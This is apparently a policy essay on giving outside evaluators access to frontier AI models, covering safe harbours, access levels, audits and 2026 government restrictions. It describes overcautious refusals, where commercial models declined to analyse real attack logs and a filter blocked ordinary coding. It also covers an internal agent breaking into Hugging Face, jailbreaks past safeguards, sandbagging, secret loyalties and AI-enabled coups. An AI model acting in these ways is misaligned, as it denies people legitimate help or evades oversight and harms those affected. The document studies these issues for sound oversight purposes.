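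"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes two commitments, modelled on protections that software companies already give people who report security flaws. The first is a legal safe harbour. A developer would promise not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its rules for reporting flaws. It would treat their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and would not claim that they had broken copyright law by bypassing technical protections. It would also waive any conflicting terms of service. To keep this protection, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, and keep details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

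A promise not to sue does little for a researcher who has lost their account, so "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" also proposes a technical safe harbour. The developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith testers, offer a transparent appeal, and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake. It would also promise not to limit research merely because the results might hurt the company. The paper particularly objects to policies that let a company decide at its "sole discretion" whether someone acted in good faith, since the research may embarrass that company.

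A malicious user could claim to be a researcher. "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" answers that the protection depends on what a person does, and anyone who breaks the law or the reporting rules loses it. This works reasonably well for lawsuits, which come after the event. It works less well for dangerous information, because a developer can't retrieve instructions for a weapon by suing the person who obtained them. For account access, the paper suggests that universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, which would create another access list, though one run by somebody other than the developer. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data.

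Reviewing accounts individually would also be a large job. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed. The company doesn't count researchers separately, so these figures don't measure how often it bans them. But tens of thousands of reversals are a good reason for a developer to have an appeals process that works.

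### What developers have adopted

Developers responded with some concessions. After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to some academic research on model safety. In *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) also credit Anthropic with a new programme that paid for jailbreaks that worked across many dangerous requests, and Cohere with permitting adversarial tests, though without an explicit legal promise. None of the seven developers they had assessed offered comprehensive protection. Klyman and colleagues argued that lawmakers should require safe harbours if companies didn't adopt them voluntarily.

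In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for businesses to reward people who report flaws, published a standard *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* that any of its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it promises not to sue good-faith testers or report them, even if they bypass technical protections, and exempts them from conflicting terms. The statement covers most of the legal half of the 2024 proposal, but it has no explicit promise to restore a suspended account and no independent review of who gets access. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but that doesn't mean it has adopted the statement.

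CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* found that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control of outside research. OpenAI selects its own network of testers, some of whom may work as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's policy supports researchers' right to publish flaws but asks them to coordinate the timing with the company. A version of the policy that Anthropic posted on HackerOne's site excludes adversarial testing of its models but invites people to report jailbreaks to a separate address.

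OpenAI has since paid for more kinds of safety research. In March 2026 it opened a public programme that rewards people for finding, among other things, ways to hijack its AI agents, provided the attack works at least half the time. The programme excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles through private programmes on particular dangers. In July it offered up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards, but applicants must give their affiliation and experience, and those it accepts must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

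That secrecy has a good reason, because publishing a working jailbreak for biology could help someone build a weapon. But the arrangement also lets OpenAI choose who tests one of its most important safeguards and prevent the testers from telling the public how it performed. An agreement that expired after the company fixed the fault, roughly like the 90-day rule in the 2024 proposal, would protect the public while letting others learn from the test.

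### Models that stay inside the company

Longpre and colleagues wrote about testing models that companies had already released. Their safe harbour would protect someone who tests Fable 5.2, but it wouldn't give that person access to Mythos 5.2 or to a model that only the developer's staff can use.

Such models may become more common. On November 24, 2026, Mills, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added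 that the company's responsibility began in training and included its own use of its models.

An internal model has already harmed an outside company. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into parts of its systems. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its internal tests of hacking ability, run with reduced safeguards, and later identified an internal-only research model as the main cause. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate with commercial providers' frontier models, which refused to process records containing real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events with GLM 5.2, a model they could run on their own computers.

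Hugging Face was attacked by a model it had no chance to examine, and then couldn't get help from the commercial models it tried. Releasing OpenAI's research model would have put a capable hacking tool in many more hands, so advocates of scrutiny have a better case for giving outsiders some way to check how a company contains its models before release, when public access is too dangerous.

Outsiders can sometimes measure the benefit of exclusive access. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) compared large US companies in Project Glasswing with Chinese companies that Anthropic's terms excluded. Within six months, flaw disclosures by the companies with access had more than doubled relative to those by the Chinese companies, with the largest increase in high-impact flaws. External researchers reported about half as many flaws in the Glasswing companies' code and moved on to code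 the model hadn't reached.

Outsiders can therefore sometimes measure the advantage, but this method works only when the users are known and publish a result. A company that uses a model to speed up its own research, or a government that uses one to find flaws for future attacks, does not have to publish anything comparable.

The most serious worry is that exclusive access could help a few people seize political power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper for the research organisation Forethought. Someone who attempts a coup today needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who may refuse. AI systems that could do those people's jobs would remove this check. Leaders could replace staff with systems loyal only to them, or the head of an AI project could give AI systems a secret loyalty that passes security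 tests and takes effect later. A small group could also gradually gain power by keeping to itself AI with superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons development.

The argument depends on AI systems much more capable than people across that work, and on someone willing to abuse them. It is a warning about what concentrated access could permit, with no evidence that anyone plans such abuse. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, made a related complaint about Fable 5's limits on AI research. Goldman quotes his objection that Anthropic would let itself use its best model to advance the frontier while hindering others who tried, and that this would increase the imbalance of power.

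Defenders of restriction can reply that releasing a model with dangerous abilities to everyone would also give those abilities to criminals and people who want to seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar instead recommend that AI projects share their strongest systems with multiple stakeholders, enforce rules against misuse, and audit the systems for secret loyalties. Their argument supports an access list that includes organisations independent of the developer and of one another. It also implies that auditors need to examine much more than a model's replies, because a system with a secret loyalty could behave perfectly in every conversation.

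## The case for giving a few vetted outsiders deep access

Thousands of people could talk to a model with a secret loyalty and never notice it, but a small team that examined the model's internal activity might. Some researchers therefore argue that a developer can limit public access to a short list, provided that it lets a few independent organisations examine the model much more deeply than any customer can. The developer would have few outsiders to vet and supervise, and the public would get a judgement from people who had seen the evidence and did not work for the company.

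The idea grew out of research on structured access. In 2023 Bucknall and Trager reviewed the access used in published studies and interviewed AI researchers about what they needed. Lack of access to the relevant models often limited the researchers' work, but their needs varied greatly between research areas. Bucknall and Trager recommended a "research API" that would give outside researchers only as much access as their work required.

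### What each kind of access can establish

The independent testers of Fable 5 found that a public model's safeguards get in the way of measuring its abilities. Charnock and colleagues add that limits on the number of requests may leave a tester with too few replies for a statistically sound result.

A developer can remove the first obstacle by switching off its filters and supplying a "helpful-only" version of the model, which it has not trained to refuse harmful requests. This is still black-box access, because the tester sees only text. Such access works well for showing that a model can do something, since one working attack is enough. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the model can't, because a better prompt or better tools might have succeeded. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors,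 which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves.

Reasoning records, also called chains of thought, are the text a model writes while working towards an answer. They help a tester tell a refusal or a deliberate failure from a real limit on the model's ability. If the model writes out the right method and then submits a wrong answer, it was capable of more. A record without such signs is weaker evidence, because it may leave out something that influenced the answer.

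Grey-box access can reveal abilities that a model rarely shows. Suppose a model answers a question correctly once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who asks 100 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing the correct answer, but one who can see the probability the model assigns to each word can calculate the chance of a particular answer directly. Fine-tuning the model with a little extra training can also bring out behaviour that prompts don't, which gives testers a better estimate of the most it could do if misused.

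With white-box access, an evaluator can examine and change the model's activations. The evaluator can train a probe, a simple program that learns to recognise a pattern of internal activity, such as the one that accompanies a lie. The evaluator can also alter the activations while the model works to see whether a hidden behaviour appears. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from models whose weights anyone can download. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues found that no external evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model, so its value there is a reasonable extrapolation from open models.

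Documents and time matter too, but they can't replace deep access to the model. A backdoor may be very hard to find through queries, even for someone who has the full training data. An evaluator with one week can make little use of hundreds of pages of internal reports.

### Three levels of access and the EU's Code

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels. At AL1, evaluators get black-box access to several versions of the model, including a helpful-only one. They can read its reasoning records, switch filters on and off, and see basic information about the training data and a fuller description of the safeguards. AL2 adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and detailed descriptions of the developer's own tests. AL3 adds white-box access, full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data.

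All three levels allow at least 20 business days, and AL3 allows more. Evaluators had a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, less than even AL1 allows. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and AL2 for significant jumps in ability. AL3 might suit a still larger jump, or a release decision that depends on the results. Mythos Preview would presumably have needed AL2 or AL3.

The levels are also an interpretation of European rules. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them a way to comply. The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The chairs who led the drafting assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the chapter, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

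A company that signs the Code must give evaluators "adequate access". This includes, "as appropriate", the model's activations, its reasoning records and the version with the fewest safeguards. Charnock and colleagues explain that an appropriate measure under the Code may be "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative, and match these standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3.

Charnock and colleagues treat AL1 as the minimum, but under the Code's opening principles, appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, which means AL2 under this matching. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that best practice may not be enough to comply and that people can reasonably disagree about what the Code requires.

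Before releasing a model, a company must have qualified independent evaluators test it, unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already met the Code's conditions, or the company searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. After release, it must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to its most capable public version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model is similarly safe. It must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators, which would address one of the complaints about Mythos Preview. It normally can't hold up their findings for more than 30 business days.

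According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission could enforce the underlying law from August 2, 2026, including by seeking its own access to models.

### Matching access to risk

A company deciding whether to grant AL2 or AL3 also needs to know the risks. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) address these for RUSI's taskforce in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They held three online workshops and drew on 39 experts, including evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and AI company staff. Their Access-Risk Matrix sets eight kinds of access against seven security risks, such as model theft and stolen passwords, and against the use of a model to cause real-world harm.

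They rate a risk high if the attack would be much harder without that kind of access, medium if the access makes the attack meaningfully easier, and low if it contributes only indirectly. Part of the matrix looks like this, with a dash where they give no rating:

| What the evaluator can do | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
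| Send prompts and read replies | Medium | – | High | Low |
| Read the model's internals | High | – | Medium | High |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| See training data | – | Medium | Low | High |

Even someone who can only send prompts gets a high rating for bypassing safeguards. Evaluators limited to black-box access can therefore still do harm, and a developer needs to protect their accounts whatever access they have.

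Hurel and colleagues consider changing a model's internals the riskiest kind of access overall. Such changes include fine-tuning, which they and Charnock and colleagues both allow at AL2. But Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is unlikely to pose significant security risks. Part of the disagreement disappears if the evaluator fine-tunes a separate copy that stays on the developer's computers. The evaluator then can't corrupt the model that customers use, though the copy may have lost its safeguards and still needs protection.

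The ratings are expert judgements rather than measured frequencies. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and note that some threats are hypothetical. The matrix also omits how much an evaluator would learn from each kind of access, so a developer can use it to choose precautions but not to decide whether the access is worth granting.

### Grading an audit of the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an auditor's conclusions deserve. The paper argues that auditors should examine the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one model can be misleading. The public model may be well protected while an internal one has wider permissions and weaker controls. The developer may change a filter a week after the test, or secure its public API but leave its training computers exposed.

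At AAL-1, an audit takes a few weeks to a few months. Auditors test several versions of one system through an API and interview key staff, but they mostly accept the company's statements without checking them. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but not deliberate concealment. The paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level.

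An AAL-2 audit takes months. Auditors get grey-box access, read internal safety documents, repeat a sample of the company's tests, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but a company could still hide an entire training run.

An AAL-3 audit lasts for years and gives auditors white-box access and the authority to examine anything. They compare the company's computing power with the work it has disclosed, because a large secret training run would leave a gap. AAL-4 is meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive its auditors. Several independent teams would make unannounced inspections and test the hardware for tampering. The paper suggests the United States and China might one day need audits like this to verify an agreement on AI safety.

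In January 2026 the paper recommended AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It described AAL-1 as achievable immediately and projected that AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026 with some investment. With more investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, though both dates were uncertain.

### Where the schemes disagree

| | Charnock and colleagues | Hurel and colleagues | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
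|---|---|---|---|
| What the scheme grades | Access to a model | Security risks of access | Confidence in an audit |
| Scale | AL1 to AL3 | Low to high risk, alongside AL1 to AL3 | AAL-1 to AAL-4 |
| Raw reasoning records start at | AL1 | AL2 | AAL-1 |
| Logits (the raw scores behind word probabilities) start at | AL3 | AL2 | AAL-1 |
| White-box access starts at | AL3 | AL3 | AAL-3 |
| Time | At least 20 business days | Not set | Weeks at AAL-1, years at AAL-3 |

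Under the RUSI version of AL1, which leaves out reasoning records, an evaluator might miss a model that works out the right answer and then deliberately gives a wrong one. Charnock and colleagues include the records at AL1 because the EU's Code already requires companies to give them to evaluators after release, and they think the security risk before release is likely to be similar.

The schemes also use the same words differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists logits under AAL-1, which it describes as black-box access, while Charnock and colleagues treat them as at least grey-box. If a company announces that evaluators had "black-box access", readers still need a list of what the evaluators could see.

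The schemes differ most in what a good result would mean. An evaluator with white-box access to one model for six weeks could meet AL3 and learn a great deal about that model. The same work would fall far short of AAL-3, because the evaluator would know little about the company's other models or who inside the company could use them. The schemes are compatible if a company reports both how deeply outsiders examined each model and how much of the company they examined.

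### Access without handing over the secrets

Evaluators mostly work through an API, which a developer can extend to let them fine-tune the model or view its activations without sharing the weights. But a skilled evaluator who sees enough detail about a model's internal activity might reconstruct parts of the model, or in the worst case its weights. Developers can make this harder by limiting what the interface returns and how often.

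Documents need different protection. Companies planning a merger often let a small "clean team" read a rival's secrets in a "clean room", an isolated office or computer system, and keep those people out of decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes similar arrangements for AI companies, including work on the developer's premises and on monitored devices that the developer supplies. A clean room stops people from taking files away, but nondisclosure agreements have to cover what they remember.

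Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its next model to pass. A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that shields data even from the people who run the machine, can protect both sides. The developer loads the model, the evaluator loads the test, and each receives only the results they agreed on. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute on Nvidia's H100 chips, though only with small systems that were not in commercial use. An enclave also doesn't withhold dangerous results that are part of the agreed output, so the evaluator could still receive a working attack.

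Training data may contain trade secrets and personal information. In a remote query, an evaluator sends a question to the developer's system and gets back only the answer, such as how many documents discuss a particular pathogen. Someone who asks enough slightly different questions might piece together an individual document. Differential privacy counters this by adding a little random noise to the answers, and Hurel and colleagues recommend it to protect data. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had found no frontier company that appeared to give evaluators more than basic information about its training data, so remote queries were probably not in regular use.

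Zero-knowledge proofs could let a developer prove a statement about its model, such as that the model produced a certain score, without revealing the model. They need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them for large models.

Logs of who connected and what they did deter misuse and help investigators afterwards, though they don't prevent theft. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging evaluators' sessions and reviewing the records. They also want accounts to expire automatically, since an account left open after an evaluation gives an intruder a way in.

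Logging can conflict with keeping the tests secret. The Code bars companies from storing or analysing what evaluators send and receive in pre-release tests without the evaluators' permission, and *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for systems in which the company can't watch the tests at all. One compromise would be to let the company record connections, file access and the volume of data leaving the system, while a third party keeps the prompts and replies in case of an investigation.

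### One question at three levels

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model is hiding an ability to break into the control systems of power stations. Of 100 test tasks, the public version solves 5 and refuses most of the others. These results, and those that follow, are invented to show what an evaluator could conclude at each of Charnock and colleagues' access levels.

**AL1.** The evaluator switches off the filters and tests the helpful-only version, which solves 30 tasks, so the public score understated the model's ability. The 70 failures may be real, or the model may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). If the reasoning records show the model finding the right method and then submitting something else, the evaluator has strong evidence of sandbagging. Otherwise, the evaluator can conclude only that the model solves at least 30 tasks and that no sign of sandbagging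 appeared in the time available.

The developer has let an outside evaluator use a model that would attack power stations if asked. The evaluator's files contain 30 working attacks and a description of the developer's filters, all of which would be valuable to a thief.

At **AL2**, the evaluator fine-tunes the model on a few hundred solved examples, and the number of new tasks it solves rises from 30 to 70. The training may have brought out a hidden skill or taught a new one. To find out which, the evaluator gives a similar but older model the same training. If that model solves only 5 more tasks, teaching is a less likely explanation, though the newer model may just learn faster. Either way, the evaluator learns that an attacker who could fine-tune the model would get a much more dangerous tool.

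This level of access exposes more than what the word probabilities reveal about the model's design. The training examples also show how to bring out the ability, and someone has to delete the modified copy of the model.

**AL3.** The evaluator tells the model to fail some easy tasks on purpose, records its activations, and trains a probe to recognise deliberate failure. The probe finds the same pattern in 40 of the 70 unexplained failures. When the evaluator suppresses the pattern, the model solves those 40 tasks. This is better evidence of hiding than the fine-tuning result, because the evaluator gave the model no examples to learn from. The developer's internal test reports may also show whether its staff saw signs of the ability.

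The developer has now exposed its training methods, the prompts it uses to test its safeguards, and details that could help someone reconstruct parts of the model. If the probe finds nothing, the evaluator still can't rule out a hidden ability, because a model that fails on its own initiative may look different inside from one told to fail.

A clean test result is more reassuring when the tests are more likely to catch a model that is hiding something. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is hiding something, and the tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests would catch such a model 30% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance only to about 7%. With a detection rate of 60%, the chance falls to about 4%, and with 90%, to about 1%.

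Nobody has good figures of this kind for frontier models. A developer could secretly train an ability into a test model and let evaluators look for it at each access level. The results would show whether evaluators with AL3 access find enough to justify what that access exposes.

### Cost, leaks and a shortage of evaluators

Deep access costs more than a public account, but the largest developers can probably afford it. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. Even that is small compared with the usage credits that Anthropic committed to Project Glasswing. The developer's staff time may be harder to spare, since the people who can set up secure access are also needed for other security work. A 20-day evaluation can also delay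 a release by about a month if the developer can't finish the model much earlier.

The objection about leaks is more serious. If evaluators leak at the same rate as customers, 50 evaluators will cause one-hundredth as many leaks as 5,000 customers. That advantage disappears if each evaluator leak does 100 times as much damage, which is plausible if evaluators hold the weights. Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023 after the company distributed it to approved researchers. The argument for deep access is therefore much stronger when the weights stay on the developer's computers.

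The familiar precautions that Charnock and colleagues recommend should work well enough against careless evaluators and ordinary thieves, but they may not stop foreign intelligence services, which might find a small research group easier to break into than a large AI company. Hurel and colleagues therefore suggest requiring evaluators to pass a security assessment before they get access.

The shortage of qualified people may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the best-equipped evaluators, assessed 30 models in two years. Longer and deeper evaluations would reduce that number unless the institute hired more staff. Adding a new team with different methods might find more than giving an existing team deeper access, because testers share blind spots.

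Many of the people with the right skills own shares in the companies they would examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit and that other team members disclose theirs. Former employees could join as specialists with a narrow task. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than about 10 or 15% of its fees. According to the paper, AI auditors would probably exceed that limit because there are so few frontier companies to audit.

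The shortage of qualified evaluators matters more because the Code makes an exception for companies that can't find one. A company could offer short deadlines and restrictive terms, attract nobody suitable, and release the model without an outside test. It would still have to justify this to the EU's AI Office and allow for the extra uncertainty in its own risk assessment. A regulator could make the exception harder to exploit by also asking what terms the company had offered.

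Vetted outsiders also depend on the company that lets them in. Today they mostly work under confidential contracts, and an evaluator who publishes harsh findings may not get another contract. Everyone else has to trust a few people without seeing their evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that funding for AAL-3 audits come from outside the company, and that a non-profit body supervise the auditors under government-approved standards, with the power to withdraw their accreditation.

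## The case for letting governments decide who gets access

A government that approves standards for auditors can go further and decide itself who may use a model. The US government began doing this in 2026, and even some of its critics accept the reasons for it.

Companies know who holds their accounts and what those people type, but not which power stations a foreign intelligence service has broken into or which flaws in military computers remain unfixed. Government agencies know some of this and can't share much of it. A company may therefore consider a release safe when an official who has seen the intelligence would disagree.

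Voters can also replace a government. Nobody elected the Anthropic staff who chose the first members of Project Glasswing, though their choice affected people far outside the member organisations. Officials who make such a choice answer to legislators and courts, at least if the public learns about it.

A law can also bind every company in a country. A developer that keeps a dangerous ability from foreign adversaries achieves little if a competitor sells it to them a month later. Agencies can also help defenders whom a company would overlook. In his June 2026 order on AI, President Trump told officials to help get cybersecurity tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

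Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day the government forced the company to withdraw two models, repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. The Center for American Progress strongly criticised the administration in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) but conceded that a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily. Olaizola Rosenblat argued in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) that the June order contained the basic structure of a workable system and that Trump's mistake was to leave it voluntary.

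### From testing agreements to an executive order

On May 5, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new government testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements from 2024. Officials were meanwhile debating a more formal role for the government. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), some wanted it to see new models first without gaining the power to block them. In late May the White House abruptly postponed an executive order on the subject after inviting AI executives to Washington. Trump signed a nearly identical order on June 2, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026).

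The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model" based on its hacking abilities. Agencies set the threshold through a classified testing process. A developer can ask for a decision while it is still building the model. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

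The Journal's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) described the 30 days as coming before a public release. The order's wording places them before even a limited release to a group like Glasswing. RUSI calls this a "preview before the preview".

Developers take part voluntarily, and under one clause nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence. The order also makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. It leaves the details to a framework that agencies had 60 days to design and that the administration has not published, so outsiders can't check whether the rules limit which officials may use a model, keep it on isolated computers or require logs of each session. These details matter because an agency that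 holds a powerful hacking tool weeks before anyone else outside the developer is an attractive target for spies.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a much stronger power. On June 12, three days after Fable 5 launched, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposing export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic had to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

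According to Anthropic, the letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the concern to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main backers. The researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

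Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether this jailbreak was dangerous. When Anthropic gave the same work to other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tried could write the demonstration code, even its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic said it had deliberately set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. In its view, the Amazon researchers had got past the filters only within this safety margin. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous help.

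Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and Facebook's former head of security, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing an analysis of the Amazon research. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis.

The government's side is harder to assess because Anthropic received only verbal evidence, but the government had some reason to be cautious. A filter that fails on a harmless request may also fail on a harmful one, and nobody could rule that out three days after the launch. Anthropic had said on June 2 that it knew of no developer with good enough safeguards, and an official who remembered this could reasonably have read the Amazon report and wanted to pause and investigate.

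Export controls were a poor response to a jailbreak, because a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, whom the directive left free to use the model. The government could also have tried the same prompts on other public models before it acted. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in Lutnick's department, later examined both the original safeguards and Anthropic's improved ones. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

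The government lifted the controls in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of American defenders. Fortune (2026) noted that the letter did not mention any change for Fable 5. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and both models returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often when programmers were doing ordinary coding and debugging.

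Anthropic also promised to give designated agencies earlier access to its most significant models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, and supply computing power for their research. DW reported that Lutnick reserved the right in his letter to reimpose restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic's promises largely resemble what companies could offer voluntarily under the June order, but it made them while the government was keeping two of its products off the market.

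Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's tests, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. Such a scale would have given the two sides specific measures to debate in June, though a government may not want to rely on one that the companies wrote.

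### The limits on GPT-5.6 Sol

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to hold back its next model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models to about 20 customers.

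Accounts differ on who chose those customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described them as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials were approving customers one at a time. OpenAI would control its customer list under the first account but not the second.

OpenAI did not consider Sol an extreme danger. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws and some of the parts an attacker would need, but under the conditions tested it did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests can't anticipate every way of using a model. It accepted the limits on access as a short-term step but objected to making them the "long-term default", because they kept good tools from defenders and ordinary users.

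CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions, according to Quartz (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8. The delay lasted less than two weeks, and unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did not have to withdraw a product people were already using. If a government is going to restrict models, this is a much better way to do it.

The government's role then appeared to grow. In mid-July, CNBC reported that officials were deciding which organisations could use the latest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Constantin wrote that the partner lists of Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programme now needed government approval (*The White House is now deciding who gets access*, 2026). A White House official denied that the White House approved releases by private companies and described participation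 as voluntary.

Both descriptions could be narrowly accurate. No published rule requires companies to seek approval, but every developer saw what happened to Fable 5. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had, in practice, created an involuntary approval system. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of American politics, reached the same conclusion.

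### The dispute over Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since 2023, usually before their release. In the weeks before Fable 5 came out, the institute and the US government helped Anthropic test its safeguards. The arrangement depends on companies' goodwill. In August, eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system but would not rule out legislation.

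Early in September, Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1 for UK safety review. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in future. On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The British fears looked more reasonable two days later, when Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British testers until US authorities had reviewed them.

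The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), a senior US official told Politico that the reason was that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) gave another reason, that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners.

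This explanation is stronger than the first. A model that finds flaws in widely used software will also find them in American government systems, and officials have good reason to want to repair those flaws before another country's staff, even an ally's, can look for them. That justifies a short delay, but less obviously one that lasts until the model is on sale. By the time Politico reported the request, anyone with an account could use the new public models. A British tester could still have learned something from a version without safeguards, but it was too late to report a fault before the launch.

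The White House's request is clearer than the companies' response. Kelly counted the episode as Anthropic's second refusal in a month, and Bloomberg reported that the company had not shared its Mythos model with the institute. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered reporters' questions at the time, and OpenAI has not confirmed whether it withheld its models because of the request.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give the institute early access without getting into trouble with the White House. The British government confirmed the next day that the institute would keep testing models before release. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying for the reversal. In *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before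 release*, Stan (2026) quoted the minister as "very confident" of access to the latest models, though he warned that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Adding a reviewer and removing one

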